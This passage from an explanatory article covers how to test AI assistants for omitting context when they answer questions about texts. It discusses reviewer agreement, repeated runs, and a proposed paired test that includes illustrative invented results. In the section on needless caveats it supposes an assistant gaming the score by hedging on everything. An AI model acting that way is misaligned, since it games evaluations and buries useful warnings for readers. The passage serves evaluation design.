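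The broadcasters' reviewers had to decide what a non-expert needed to know about each story, and checking a single answer could take several hours. Missing context is easier to test for in old texts, because reviewers can decide in advance which verse or exception an answer should include.

### Do reviewers agree with each other?

The accuracy of a missing-context rate depends on the reviewers' judgements. The broadcasters' project teams checked every significant issue their journalists reported, which should have removed many false alarms but would not have found omissions that the first reviewer missed. The study's description of its methods also does not include how often two journalists agreed about the same answer.

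Experts with the same training can still disagree a great deal about whether a text supports a claim. In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues, 2026), two legal experts read 1,015 passages from French court decisions, each paired with an article of the Civil Code, and decided whether the court was applying the article's rule without naming it. They agreed on 66.6% of the pairs, and a third expert settled the other 339.

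Some of that agreement would have happened by chance. Researchers correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The first expert answered yes for 50% of the pairs and the second for 67%. Two people answering at random at those rates would agree on 0.50 × 0.67 + 0.50 × 0.33, or 50%, of the pairs. The experts agreed on 66.6%, so kappa is (0.666 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.33, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A study with only one of these experts would have reported either 50% or 67%, depending on the expert.

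In one dispute, a court had called a copy of a credit agreement only "a beginning of proof in writing". Article 1361 of the Civil Code uses that concept, so the second expert answered yes. The first expert answered no because consumer credit has its own rules of proof in another code, and the third agreed with the first. The researchers' best system, which combined four models, wrongly answered yes with 87% confidence.

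Among pairs whose final label was no, that system wrongly answered yes for 14.3% of those the experts had disagreed about and 8.4% of the others. Floro and colleagues report these rates but emphasize that two-thirds of the errors (45 of 66) fell on the third of all pairs that the experts disputed. That comparison overstates the link between expert disagreement and error, because the system could make this error only on the 565 pairs labeled no, and the experts had disputed 314 of those. If the errors had been spread evenly across the 565 pairs, about 37 of the 66 would have fallen on disputed ones.

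In each of those 45 errors, the system had given the same answer as one of the two experts, so some may be defensible readings that the third expert voted against. The pairs were also unusually hard, because the researchers kept only those that another model, OpenAI's o3, had accepted as matches. Reviewers would probably agree more often about whether an answer mentions Exodus 21:21.

### Does the assistant give the same answer twice?

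The broadcasters collected one answer from each assistant for each question in each set, so they could not tell a stable error from an occasional one. In the project behind its 2026 report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff rated the repeated answers to 22 of those questions by hand. One of their five criteria was consistency, meaning that a chatbot gives materially the same answer over time and when someone rephrases the question.

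Many of the answers were accurate, and Full Fact found clear inconsistencies in only a handful of cases. In one of them, a model abandoned a coherent answer. The report also describes several models making an error much like omitting an exception. They presented a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere, without saying that the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

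Models can be inconsistent on easy questions too. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind published a test in December 2026 of whether models answer such questions correctly every time, and that the best model scored 92.4%.

A reviewer who asks a question only once can easily miss an occasional omission. If an assistant leaves out an exception one time in five, a single answer has an 80% chance of including it. The chance that every answer includes it falls to 33% with five runs (0.8⁵) and 11% with ten. Repeating a question tests how reliable the assistant is on that question, but not how it handles other texts, so a test needs both repeated runs and many texts.

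### A paired test for questions about sources

A more precise test would replace the broad question about "sufficient context" with a choice between two reference answers. Each item would include a question, a passage and the passage's context. Before collecting any answers, experts would write one reference answer from the passage alone and another from the full text.

| Type of item | Question | Answer from the passage alone | Answer from the full text |
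|---|---|---|---|
| Context matters | Did Exodus always punish a master who beat a slave to death? | Yes | No, not if the slave lived a day or two |
| Context matters | Did the Emancipation Proclamation free people enslaved in New Orleans? | Yes | No, Lincoln exempted the city |
| Control | Which amendment ended slavery as an institution in the United States? | The Thirteenth | The Thirteenth |
| Contested | Did Deuteronomy protect every runaway slave? | Yes | Readers disagree |

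Researchers would then ask each question in three ways, starting a new conversation each time. The assistant would first get only the passage, then the full text, and finally no text but the ability to search. Here are some invented results for 200 items on which context matters:

| What the assistant gets | Passage-only answer | Full-text answer | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage only | 150 | 30 | 20 |
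| Full text | 30 | 160 | 10 |
| Open search | 56 | 124 | 20 |

The *context-loss rate* is the share of answers that match the passage-only reference even though the assistant had the full text. Here it is 30 out of 200, or 15%. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval, with p as the rate and n as the number of items, is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

This gives 15%, with a range of roughly 10% to 20%. The formula treats the items as independent, so 200 questions about 200 different texts would be much better than 200 questions about Exodus. For the same reason, researchers should not count five runs of the 200 items as 1,000 items.

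The passage-only answers are not necessarily mistakes when the assistant has only the passage, though a careful assistant would warn that it was reading an excerpt. This condition reveals what the model already knows. In the example, the model gave the full-text answer to 30 questions without seeing the context, presumably from memory, so its correct answers to those questions don't show that it can read context. If all 30 were also correct with the full text, leaving them out would raise the context-loss rate to 30 out of 170, or 18%. Famous verses would produce many questions like these, so the set should include obscure statutes and unpublished letters.

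With open search, 28% of the answers match the passage-only reference, 13 points more than with the full text. Most of the difference probably comes from the search. A record of the pages the assistant opened would help confirm this by showing whether it reached the exception.

Giving two assistants the same items also makes it easier to compare them. Suppose a second assistant loses the context on 20 items, or 10%, and the first assistant also failed on 18 of those. The first then failed alone on 12 items and the second on only 2. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 1% of the time. Comparing only their intervals, which overlap, could make the difference look like chance.

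Two reviewers should compare each answer with a reference without knowing which assistant wrote it or what text the assistant was given, and the researchers should publish the reviewers' level of agreement (kappa). A model could do the first sorting if researchers validated its results against human judgments, as the Colombian law study did. An automatic check of whether the text supports the answer could not replace this review, because it would probably approve most of the 30 failures.

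To estimate how often assistants mislead people in everyday use, researchers would need a sample of real questions, like the searches the broadcasters used, as well as the context-loss rate. The rate alone would not be enough, because experts would have chosen the items for their missing context. If context changed the answer to one in ten real questions about sources, a context-loss rate of 15% would mean that about 1.5% of answers to such questions misled people by leaving out context.

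### Catching needless caveats

An assistant could score well on these items by attaching exceptions and warnings to everything. Control items would catch this, because their context doesn't change the answer and both reference answers are the same. For example, an assistant asked which amendment ended slavery would fail if it replied "it depends", but not if it replied "the Thirteenth" and added the exception for convicted criminals.

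Needless caveats could outnumber useful ones even at a moderate rate, because questions that don't depend on missing context are probably much more common than questions that do. Suppose an assistant wrongly hedges on 25 of 100 control items and, as in the example, gives the full-text answer on 80% of the items where context matters. If 100 of 1,000 real questions depend on context, it would give 80 useful warnings and 225 needless ones. Only about a quarter of its warnings would matter, and readers might start to skip them. Researchers should therefore publish the rate of needless caveats next to the context-loss rate.

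### Scoring contested readings

Some passages have no single full-text answer. To identify them, two experts who disagree about the subject could each write the full-text reference separately, before anyone collects answers. If the references give the same answer, as they should for Exodus 21:20, the item goes into the main set. If they differ, as they might for Deuteronomy 23:15–16, it goes into a contested set.

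An answer to a contested item would pass if it reported the main readings and fail if it presented one of them as settled. If the question named a tradition, such as the Hanafi school, the reference answer would give that tradition's position instead. The French study asked a third expert to break ties, but researchers should not do so for contested items, because an assistant could then lose marks for a reading that one of the experts accepts.

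Reviewers may also discover disputes when they read the answers after the test. If 30 of the 200 items in the example turned out to be contested, and 10 of the 30 failures were among them, the context-loss rate on the remaining items would be 20 out of 170, or 12%. The researchers should then publish both the original rate of 15% and the new rate of 12%, with a list of the items they moved.
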